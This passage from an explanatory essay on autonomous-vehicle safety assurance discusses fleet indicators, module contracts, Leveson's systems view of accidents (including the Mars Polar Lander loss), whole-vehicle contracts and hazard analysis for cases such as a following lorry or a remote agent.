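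An indicator requires much less than a formal contract, because the company can choose the threshold from experience and doesn't have to prove that the car is safe whenever every indicator is within its limit. This makes indicators practical for a whole fleet, but they may leave gaps between the claims.

### Accidents in which every part works

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at MIT, argues that safety depends on the whole system and that engineers can't establish it by checking parts separately. She describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The sensors in its legs could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software probably treated this signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 m above the surface. Both the sensors and the software had done what their designers required. The school-bus failures may have been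 similar, if Waymo's prediction system was right that the bus would soon move.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) raises the related problem that contracts aren't enough if information changes meaning as it passes between modules. In the side-mirror example, each module could meet its own contract and the car could still pass too close.

Contracts can answer part of this objection, because they can also describe the whole car. Vin and colleagues' top-level contract does this, and if the module contracts leave out an assumption it needs, the proof should fail. Astorga and colleagues go further by deriving perception's permitted errors from the safety of the whole vehicle. A data engine could also save every event in which the car broke a whole-system contract while each module met its own. Retraining perception wouldn't be the right fix for these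 events, because the engineers divided the task wrongly between the modules.

This answer covers only the properties and interactions that somebody has included. The van contract omits a lorry following close behind, which might hit the car when it correctly brakes for the van, and the remote agent who tells a stopped car that it may proceed. In Leveson's own method, system-theoretic process analysis, engineers list the commands that could be dangerous in some circumstances and trace how the system might issue them. If they did this before writing the contracts, they would probably include the lorry and the agent. The company would still need random clips, crash reports and complaints from the public to find hazards that none of its contracts cover.
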